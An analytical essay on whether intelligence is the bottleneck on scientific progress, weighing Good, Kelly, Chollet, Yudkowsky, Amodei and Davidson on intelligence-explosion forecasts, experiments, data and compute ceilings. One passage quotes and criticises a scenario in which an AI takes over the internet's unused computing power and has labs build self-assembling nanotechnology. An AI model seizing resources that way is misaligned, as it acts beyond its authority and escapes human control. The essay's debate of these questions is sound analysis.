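# Is Intelligence the Bottleneck on Scientific Progress?

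## The argument and the claim it opposes

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very quickly. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its name and its classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection).

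Later writers made the claim more precise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a version in which the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above the average human's. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold before month 18, an increase that would take twenty years if it doubled every two years.

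Good's argument depends mostly on his premise that designing machines is intellectual work. If design is purely intellectual, a more intelligent machine does it better and can build a machine that designs better still. But if design also takes experiments on scarce chips, fresh data and a lot of trial and error, then an ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at only part of the job, and the speed of improvement depends on the rest.

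Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), warns that automated AI research might take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, too fast for society to prepare. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Both forecasts fail if intelligence is not the bottleneck on research.

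The opposing argument is that intelligence is not the bottleneck, because a mind also depends on things outside it to make discoveries. It needs an environment to act in and learn from, and a cell culture takes days or weeks to grow no matter how intelligent the observer is. It needs data, and thinking cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken. It needs tools, such as microscopes, particle colliders and computer chips, which must first be built. And it needs culture, the knowledge and techniques that earlier generations worked out and that no individual could reinvent alone. Because all four develop slowly, a much smarter mind would spend most of its time waiting for them. The discovery of better AI depends on them too, so Good's loop would stall.

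Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, gave the best-known version of the argument from experiments and data in *Thinkism* (2008), his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He extended it to the design of AI in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which Wired ran in April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*. Later in 2017, François Chollet, the creator of the Keras deep-learning library, made the argument from environment and culture in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay cites a 2015 email survey in which 29% of responding AI researchers called such an explosion likely or highly likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving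 Grace* accepted many of the limits but disputed how long they would last. A newer variant concerns AI research itself. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that an AI system needs real-world data to master a researcher's skills. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and less data.

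### Planes, pilots and the marginal returns to intelligence

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the output of a process. Bottlenecks arise among complementary inputs, where more of one is of little use without more of the other. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it is out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help much.

If an air force has 100 planes and 40 pilots, each recruit puts another plane in the air until there are 100 pilots. The next recruit stays on the ground because pilots now outnumber planes. Planes and pilots are both essential throughout, but only the scarcer one is the bottleneck. Showing that planes are essential therefore doesn't show that they are in short supply.

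Economists call the extra output from a little more labour, land or capital the marginal return to that input. Amodei proposes applying the same concept to intelligence, asking how much faster minds solve a given problem when they become somewhat more capable and all else stays fixed. These returns vary with the problem. Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better, because physicists already have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. In biology, Amodei guesses that major techniques such as gene editing would be discovered ten or more times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), describes how one could calculate the returns for each field from the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity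 at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

Some inputs are substitutes rather than complements. One can replace another, so a shortage of one need not hold up the work. Nobody has settled whether computing power and researchers' labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data on four leading AI labs from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that the two inputs were substitutes under one model and complements under the other.

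### Three readings of the claim

People who deny that intelligence is the bottleneck may mean different things. They may mean that research is so short of everything else that better minds would add almost nothing. They may mean only that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, so that no discovery in the natural sciences comes from thought alone. Or they may mean that more intelligence speeds research up, but only to a maximum that the other inputs set.

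This confusion matters because critics tend to argue for insufficiency and then draw conclusions that only negligible returns or a low ceiling would support. Kelly's *Thinkism* is a clear example. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears and tells readers they can relax. Yet Kelly has no doubt that such an AI would accelerate science, and hopes it would do so significantly. Hardly anyone defends negligible returns outright. Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have seriously raised the possibility, but adds that neither seems to hold the view fully.

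Progress could be very fast even if intelligence alone is not enough to produce it. Pilots can't fly without planes, but an air force with 100 planes and 40 pilots would still fly two and a half times as much if it hired 60 more pilots. People who expect an intelligence explosion can also accept that intelligence is not enough. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says he knows of no major technical voice in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who claims that problem-solving can go on independently of its environment. Both sides therefore already accept what a critic would show by proving that experiments are necessary.

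The ceiling on how much intelligence can speed up research depends on how much of the time is spent waiting for experiments. If a project takes twelve months, six of thinking and six of waiting, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it in six, doubling the speed. If only one of the twelve months were spent waiting, they could work twelve times as fast. If eleven were, the gain would be at most about 9%, which is close to negligible, unless they found a way to need fewer experiments. Experiments are equally necessary in all three cases, so Kelly's conclusion depends on the further claim that thinking may be only a small part of science. Kelly makes this claim almost in passing and offers no measurement of how small that part is.

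AI research is most likely to run short of computing power for experiments. Economists have estimated how well labour and capital substitute for each other in the wider economy, and Davidson works out what those estimates would imply if they also held for AI research. Unlimited AI researchers with no new hardware would then raise the pace of software progress to at most somewhere between 2 and about 100 times today's. An intelligence explosion is plausible at the top of that range but not at the bottom.

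How high the ceiling on research speed must be to allow an explosion depends on what counts as one. Davidson's test is a gain of five orders of magnitude in effective training compute, in under a year, without more hardware. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.) Suppose, for illustration, that better software multiplies effective compute by four in an ordinary year. A hundred-thousandfold gain would then take a little over eight years, so fitting it into one would require research to run more than eight times as fast on average. One estimate for American manufacturing implies a ceiling of about six, which would rule this out, though AI could still make up to six years of progress in each calendar year. A ceiling of thirty would allow an explosion but not guarantee one. If good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, as Thorstad argues,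 the pace could slow long before it reached any ceiling. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible for AI research and puts the chance of an explosion, by this test, at 10 to 40%.

So among the bottleneck claims, only negligible returns or a low ceiling count against an intelligence explosion, and only if they hold in AI research. Slow cell metabolism could delay a cure for cancer by decades without delaying the next AI system. Kelly's medical examples therefore bear on what a superintelligence could do for medicine, but not on whether one will soon exist. Kelly addresses that second question in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data and trial and error as well as intelligence. Amodei comes closer to this view than one might expect. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than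 people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence diminish.

### Better minds, faster minds and more minds

"More intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean better individual minds, faster minds or more of them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the extreme forms quality, speed and collective superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, compares them to baking better cakes, baking a cake faster and baking more cakes. The forms differ even on small tasks. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

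They matter more where experiments are slow. If an experiment on cells takes six weeks, a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human would experience the wait as more than eleven years, but the experiment would still take six weeks. Extra minds can run other experiments in the meantime if there is laboratory space, but they cannot shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. A better mind might shorten the series by choosing more informative experiments or by inventing a measurement that makes several of the old ones unnecessary. Participants in the debate disagree about how much room there is for this, and the twelve-month example above assumed there was none.

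The critics mostly picture a better individual mind. Kelly imagines physicists a thousand times smarter who have no collider, and Chollet's own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, contrasts the brain with the environment and civilisation around it. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one agent and a hundred if they seem from outside to pursue goals coherently. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, has millions of members, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Kelly and Amodei can therefore mean rather different things by "more intelligence" when they disagree about it.

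Davidson points out that the economic estimates behind the ceilings describe the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and that they often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Worker quality could matter much more than numbers. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would go if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and AI researchers have some reason to think highly of talent in their own field, but no estimate from manufacturing addresses the effect of worker quality.

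The historical record has the same gap. It has plenty of evidence about how more minds affect science, some about better minds, and almost none about minds that run a hundred times faster. Arguments from principle can show that some experiments are unavoidable, but can hardly show how many. Economic models can calculate the limit a bottleneck puts on progress, but they need numbers that are hard to get. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think that the data and assumptions in use are shakier than most people realise.

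Counts of simultaneous discovery, where two or more people independently find the same thing at about the same time, help show whether any one scientist was indispensable. Case histories can show whether an instrument or an idea was missing before a famous discovery. Natural experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because an event outside researchers' control changes one factor, such as access to a laboratory or a journal, for some scientists and not for others. Studies of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people build up over generations, test how much of human ability belongs to individuals and how much comes from the knowledge and technique passed down to them. The newest and most direct evidence is what AI systems had and had not sped up in science by December 2026.

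## Arguments from principle: can thinking replace experiments?

In *Thinkism*, Kelly criticises a scenario in which people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In the version Kelly quotes, the AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict what shape a given chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier brings proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Within a few years nanotechnology has cured cancer and heart disease and ended death, in time to save Kurzweil.

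Kelly objects that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. It does include some physical work, since there are laboratories and a courier in it, but nothing ever goes wrong. Every protein folds as predicted and does its job at the first attempt, which is why two days of waiting are enough. (AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has since put the folding step to the test, after learning from shapes that laboratories had measured.)

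In his 2017 essay, Kelly argues that thinking can't make up for missing data. Nobody knows how cells age, and the answer isn't in the scientific literature, so an AI that read everything and thought about it would still not know. Nor could it work out how to achieve fusion in a day from the records of past fission experiments. Both problems require many experiments, and Kelly adds that the results contradict one another and so call for still more. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cells under study. In particle physics, the delay comes from building colliders, without which even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new. Kelly therefore expects no instant discoveries in the first day, or even the first year, after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

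He still expects AI to speed up science. He went from saying "hopefully" in 2008 to "certainly" by 2017, partly because he thinks AI will ask questions that no human would ask. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of the essay published in The Technium, he adds that imaginative or persistent scientists often succeed where the smartest fail. This is a weak reason to doubt AI, since software doesn't get tired of repeating an experiment.

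The collider is a good example of an experiment that thinking can't replace, because rival theories may differ only at energies no existing machine can reach. But "nothing new" is too strong, since physicists do find new things in old data, and much smarter ones might design a cheaper collider. The cell is a weaker example. Its metabolism determines how long one experiment takes, but not how many experiments a discovery needs. Kelly's forecast depends on that number, but he says only "tons."

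### How much the existing data can tell

Data from old experiments may already contain some of the answers Kelly wants from new ones. In two pieces written before *Thinkism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people get far too little out of their data. Both pieces measure evidence in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question that splits the possibilities evenly, so each bit halves the number that remain.

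In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 27 halvings bring 100 million down to less than one. A test that each false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides only about 20 bits, and would still let through about a hundred false hypotheses.

Yudkowsky applies this to a remark by Einstein. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, and a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory. "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord," Einstein said. "The theory is correct." Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable, because Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick his equations out of a vast number of possible ones. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just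 enough evidence to find the theory but not enough to make it much more than 50% likely.

If that is right, the eclipse added less evidence than people suppose, because Einstein already knew the physics that provided the decisive evidence. But the same reasoning sets a minimum amount of evidence, which quantifies Kelly's premise. Yudkowsky writes that no brain can single out a correct 10-bit hypothesis with fewer than 10 bits of evidence, even by intuition.

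The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. If a thousand physicists each backed a different theory, and one of the theories was true, one physicist would be right by chance, without any evidence. Finding out which one would still take about ten bits of evidence. Hanson's point therefore weakens the claim about how much evidence Einstein had in 1919, but science as a whole still needs that evidence.

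Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the bolder claim. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that conveys one bit per second. After about seven weeks, the 4,194,304 bits received form a picture. The next picture starts ten years later. From a handful of these pictures, people work out much of the physics of another universe, where the senders live and think far more slowly than humans do. Humanity eventually tricks the senders into mixing some vials that arrive by post, and nanotechnology follows, much as in the scenario Kelly attacked. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He grants that there is a limit, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he puts that limit far above anything people achieve. He says that a superintelligence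 with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, took the apple literally in a 2023 essay and concluded that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. The frames of a video mostly repeat one another. Once a mind has worked out that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. Nor do the frames show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. On video they fall side by side without drawing together, which looks like evidence against Newton to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory only by building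 a delicate balance with a 160 kg ball and shutting out every draught. titotal expects that an AI could have deduced the laws of physics far faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without them.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that it would be the leading hypothesis, so titotal is partly answering a stronger claim. Someone good enough at mathematics can think of a theory without data but needs data to choose it over its rivals, and on that point titotal has the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's own story supports this. Ten years after the first picture, nearly all the best minds on Earth still have two rival models, and the first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to favour one of them.

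How much a better mind could learn from existing data therefore depends on whether instruments picked up the relevant effect. Biology seems to be a mixed case. Amodei believes that scientists who were better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of major discoveries. He also says that biologists rarely have clean data that separate one effect from thousands of others, and rereading existing data won't fix that.

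### Finding one hypothesis among 1,024

To put numbers on the disagreement, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and every experiment takes a month and gives a yes/no answer. A laboratory that tests the hypotheses one at a time will need about 512 months on average, or nearly 43 years. A cleverer experimenter finds experiments that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses. The first leaves 512, the next leaves 256, and after ten months only one is left.

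The experimenter can also run all ten experiments at once. To do this, they number the hypotheses from 0 to 1,023 and write each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first experiment tests whether the first digit of the true hypothesis's number is a 1, the second tests the second digit, and so on. No experiment depends on the result of another, so the project takes a month.

| Method | Experiments | Months |
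|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis at a time in one laboratory | About 512 on average | About 512 |
| Every hypothesis separately, 1,023 laboratories at once | 1,023 | 1 |
| Halving the field, one experiment after another | 10 | 10 |
| Halving the field, all experiments at once | 10 | 1 |

Picking one hypothesis out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, however clever the experimenter is, but a cleverer experimenter can learn more from each experiment. Testing a single hypothesis yields about 0.01 bits on average, because the answer will almost certainly be no, while an experiment that rules out half the hypotheses yields a full bit. Money can partly substitute for cleverness. If each experiment takes a month, 1,023 laboratories testing one hypothesis each can finish in a month, but finishing sooner requires a faster experiment.

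The example supports both sides. Kelly is right that the waiting never falls to zero. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The example shows that this is possible, but not that human scientists are anywhere near that wasteful. They already try to choose informative experiments, and there may be no experiment that rules out half the hypotheses. If the hypotheses were 1,024 genes, any of which might cause a disease, the obvious way to rule out half would be to switch off 512 of them at once, but the cell would probably die whichever half contained the gene responsible. The example also assumes that someone has already listed the hypotheses and that the true one is among them. In real science, making that list may be the hardest part and the one where intelligence helps most.

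Noise raises the number of experiments needed. If each result has a probability *p* of being wrong, an experiment yields at most 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. With one wrong result in ten, that is about 0.53 bits, so a reliable answer takes at least 19 experiments instead of 10. Simply repeating each of the ten experiments five times and taking the majority result would require 50 experiments and identify the right hypothesis about 92% of the time. Noise is part of why drug trials are slow. Amodei points out that most new drugs barely work, so trials need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. Doubling the size of the effect usually cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. A mind that designed better drugs would therefore also get faster trials, even if the rules stayed the same.

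Richer measurements reduce the number of rounds needed. An experiment with four possible outcomes can yield two bits, which cuts ten rounds to five. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that runs 1,536 chemical experiments at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. If each hypothesis were about one compound, such a machine could test all 1,024 separately in a single run. The experimenter wouldn't need to be clever about choosing tests, though inventing the machine took intelligence.

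Prior knowledge also helps. Suppose earlier research has made one hypothesis 50% likely, while the other 1,023 share the rest. An experimenter who tests the likeliest one first has a 50% chance of finishing in a month and otherwise needs about ten more, for an average of six months. Prior knowledge can help even more than this. *Think Twice* mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. Picking one face out of 1,024 famous ones takes only ten bits, so the portrait contained more than enough information, but it would have been useless to someone who had never seen a picture of Napoleon. Yudkowsky's argument also applies here. If a better reading of the existing literature could rule out all but 32 of the hypotheses, only five experiments would be left to do.

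The hardest delays to avoid come from experiments that must be done in sequence. Sometimes researchers can't even set up an experiment until they know the last result, for example because they need to breed mice with the gene it identified. If each step takes a month, ten such steps take ten months, no matter how many laboratories are available. If each experiment has two possible results and researchers can prepare for both, they can run all the possible follow-ups in advance, but then three steps take 7 experiments instead of 3, and ten steps take 1,023 instead of 10. A single step takes decades if it is a study of ageing in people. So a superintelligence would help most in fields where many short experiments can run at the same time, and least where each result takes years and determines what to try next.

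Yudkowsky's side accepts the general point. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car shortens the travel but not the hour in the shop.

### Simulation as a substitute

One way to spend less time on physical experiments is to simulate them on a computer. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in the 1990s. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because it tests possibilities in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left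 other animals.

Kelly anticipated this in 2008. He accepted that people would one day simulate a cell many times faster than life, but said someone would still have to test the model against real cells, which live at their own pace. In 2017 he added that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Simplified simulations help researchers narrow down the options, he said, but can't replace the final test.

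Kelly is right that every fast model leaves things out, but often this does no harm. Engineers can design a sound bridge without modeling its individual atoms. *Think Twice* agrees with Kelly that models need physical tests, and makes the better point that researchers can keep using the parts that pass. Testing a model takes calendar time only once, however many questions researchers then use it to answer. Suppose biologists spent two years testing a model of a cell, then used it to answer 10,000 questions that would each have taken a month in the laboratory. The testing would average less than two hours per question.

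It is hard to know which questions the model can answer reliably. A drug that works in a way nobody has modelled before may depend on exactly what the model leaves out, and then the only way to learn its effects is to give it to a living thing and wait. AI systems may differ in how well they judge when to trust a model. Jack Clark describes a benchmark for this skill, SciResearch-Eval, in which AI agents design experiments to measure a material's thermal properties by heating it, and are given a simulator that may be physically wrong.

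So simulation removes much of the waiting in fields with well-tested models, like bridge building. Kelly chose his examples from fields where it removes little, like the study of human ageing, in which the models are poor and each test of them takes years.

### Amodei's five limits and the ways around them

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The first two cover Kelly's examples of cells and colliders, though Amodei also applies the first to hardware, existing software and anything that involves communicating with people. He uses "intrinsic complexity" mostly to mean chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend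 the forecast by only ten days. The human constraints include the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The physical limits include the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit.

Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute limits. He expects the other limits to constrain progress heavily at first, then less as intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. AI might develop laboratory methods that let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now need live animals to learn. It might also help build the bigger accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper and less necessary. In the example of the 1,024 hypotheses, Kelly assumes that an experiment takes a month, while Amodei expects someone to invent one that takes a day.

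Amodei still thinks progress in biology needs some minimum amount of time. His main forecast is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in that time, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. The average speed is the same for a thousand years of progress in ten as for a hundred in one, but ten years leave time for several rounds of slow experiments, and one year may not. He thinks researchers have to repeat experiments and hardware designs a certain number of times to learn what nobody can deduce, however many they run in parallel.

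His evidence that intelligence is scarce in biology is that a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many come from small and neglected projects. He also thinks some discoveries could have been made years earlier, and his main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The repeat discoverers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and better students, and these may contribute as much to the next discovery as talent does.

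The general claim that intelligence gets around the limits "over time" is almost impossible to refute. It has no deadline, so its defenders can say of any remaining bottleneck that AI hasn't got around it yet. Amodei's forecast for biology is easier to test. He counts about one major discovery a year, mostly new techniques for measuring or altering living things, and credits these discoveries with more than half of the field's progress. He expects AI to raise the rate to ten or more a year. If AI systems that met his definition had directed biological research for ten years and the rate was still one or two a year, he would be wrong about biology.

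Signs could appear much earlier. Intelligence can get around slow experiments by reducing the number needed, shortening each one, or reducing how many must run one after another. Researchers could track all three as AI systems improve. If several generations of better systems did most of the thinking in a field and none of these measures changed, the added intelligence would not be easing the bottleneck. Amodei's own example is replacing animal experiments, so it would count heavily against his view if cell-based tests designed by AI kept predicting human reactions no better than mice do.

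Slow drug approvals would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be regulation rather than biology. Laboratory work before human trials would be a cleaner test. The start date is also open to dispute. Amodei counts from the arrival of his "country of geniuses", so a defender could always explain a disappointing decade by saying that the systems weren't good enough yet. Kelly's forecast is no easier to pin down, since his only deadline is that nothing instant will happen within the first year. If AI produced a century's worth of progress in biology in the ten years after that, both men could claim to have been right.

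## Arguments from principle: is intelligence limited by its surroundings?

Kelly's objection would apply even to a perfect mind, which would still have to wait for cells to grow. Chollet's 2017 essay goes deeper. He doubts that intelligence is something a mind has on its own, which engineers could increase by improving the mind and leaving everything else alone. As numbered premises, his argument runs roughly like this:

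1. Intelligence is always specialised for a situation, so there is no general intelligence to increase.
2. A brain becomes intelligent only by growing up with a body and a culture.
3. People with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional things in proportion, so something other than their brains must be holding them back.
4. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, science and other people. Civilisation designs AI, and no single mind could.
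5. When one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, so systems that improve themselves do so at a roughly linear pace.

The first two premises could be true without ruling out an explosion, since an AI might learn its situation and its culture quickly. The other three matter more, because they concern how much a better brain would add. Yudkowsky disputes all five in the MIRI reply, sometimes with an argument and sometimes with little more than his own expectation.

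### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Chollet's first premise relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose someone sees two coin tosses and has to predict the third. If all eight sequences of three tosses are equally likely, the third toss is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the first two were, so every prediction method is right half the time, however intelligent the predictor.

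Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns. Suppose the coin has a fixed bias, and the predictor has no idea what it is. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is 3/4 after two heads. Someone who bets on whichever side has come up more often, and guesses when the two sides are tied, will predict the third toss correctly two-thirds of the time.

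Laplace's rule works whether the coin lands heads 73% of the time or 7%. People are more general, because they would notice if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, while the rule would keep giving heads a probability of about 50%. Solomonoff induction is far more general than people. It is an ideal method that can learn any pattern a computer program could generate, though no real computer could run it.

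This argument defeats Chollet's use of the theorem. Some methods are more general than others in a world like ours, and "general intelligence" needn't mean more than that. But the coin example doesn't show how far a machine could surpass human intelligence.

Chollet also doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus would even learn to use eight limbs, because it is built for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. His prediction about the robot is a guess, but people's ability to drive and fly is good evidence that human learning extends well beyond what evolution prepared them for.

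Yudkowsky also asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body. Everyone agrees that a general learner needs some experience of a new situation, but it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. Chollet's essay never estimates how much, and without an estimate the premise can't show that progress would be slow. Yudkowsky doesn't offer an estimate either, since his three days are hypothetical.

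### Feral children and the game of Go

To support the second premise, Chollet points to feral children, who grow up outside human society and can't acquire language or human behaviour afterwards. He admits the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because some of these children may have had disabilities before their families abandoned them.

Yudkowsky compares feral children to children who grow up without seeing anything. The visual part of the brain develops poorly without light, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Our ancestors all grew up with light and among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without either. Evidence from feral children therefore can't show how much of intelligence comes from culture, or whether an engineer could design a mind that needs less of it. Yudkowsky is right about what this evidence can prove,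 though studies of cumulative culture give better reasons to think that technology depends on culture.

Yudkowsky's evidence that a mind can do without culture is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Human masters learn from other masters and from many recorded games, and Yudkowsky thinks that even the most talented person who had to work out the game alone would lose to a low-ranked professional. The original AlphaGo started from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself millions of times. According to Scientific American, within days it could defeat the earlier versions that had beaten the world's best players. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake human knowledge of reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way.

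Go is a counterexample to the general rule that no mind can surpass a culture's skill without first learning from that culture. But Go is a weak analogy for science. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Three million games in three days would be more than eleven a second. If each game took a month, like many experiments on cells, playing three million in a row would take 250,000 years. Every game of Go also ends with a clear score, unlike an experiment.

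The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare games with driving in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, needed a few hours to master a game. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better software could handle more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took over two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

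AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a published reply, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took two decades because the software learned poorly from its data, and better AI might learn faster. That is a good point about learning, even though a teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things move. But somebody also has to check that the car is safe. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a car, however intelligent, must drive about 300 million miles without causing one before its makers can be 95% confident from that record alone that it is no worse.

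AI research lies somewhere between Go and driving. Its experiments run on computers, and many produce a score, but a large training run costs vastly more than a game of Go, and a high test score doesn't guarantee that a system is useful.

### What exceptional people can show

Chollet argues that if intelligence were decisive, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but they don't. He held to this view in a later interview, excerpted in the AI Podcast clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. There he says that many brilliant people today are like Einstein before his fame, because they have never met a big problem at the right time.

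Einstein is an awkward example for Chollet's argument, because he published special relativity in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, with no laboratory or university post. Chollet may well be right that a lot of talent never finds a suitable problem, but that would be less of an obstacle for AI. A laboratory could assign a thousand copies of a system to a thousand problems and see which ones made progress.

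IQ is also the wrong scale for the argument, because test designers set the scores by rank. An IQ of 160 means that someone outscores all but about one person in 30,000, not that they have 60% more intelligence than average, so nobody can say what achievement "in proportion" would look like.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people differ too little for their achievements to show what other kinds of mind could do. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. It also couldn't have contained complex new machinery, because any complex ability that evolves must be nearly universal. Suppose a mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes. Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't prove that no human can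 walk on the Moon, given that the smartest chimpanzees aren't building rockets.

The genetic argument is strong, and it means Chollet can't infer a limit on AI from the lives of clever people. The comparison with chimpanzees is less conclusive than Yudkowsky suggests. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without building rockets, so the Moon landings required accumulated culture as well as human brains. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were exposed to some of that culture and didn't learn to do science, so the brain clearly mattered too. But neither fact shows how much a better brain than ours would add to the culture people already have. Data on scientists' talent and output come closer to answering that question.

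### One mind against a civilisation

Chollet's fourth premise is that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, over a long time and with much help from its books and machines. His answer to whether those AIs could then build something greater than themselves is "no more than any of us can."

Yudkowsky says Chollet's argument must also assume that once a civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, showed that this is false as a general rule. Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different from playing chess. He could reply that chess, like Go, has fixed rules and needs no experiments, but then his argument would depend on the need for experiments rather than on the role of civilisation.

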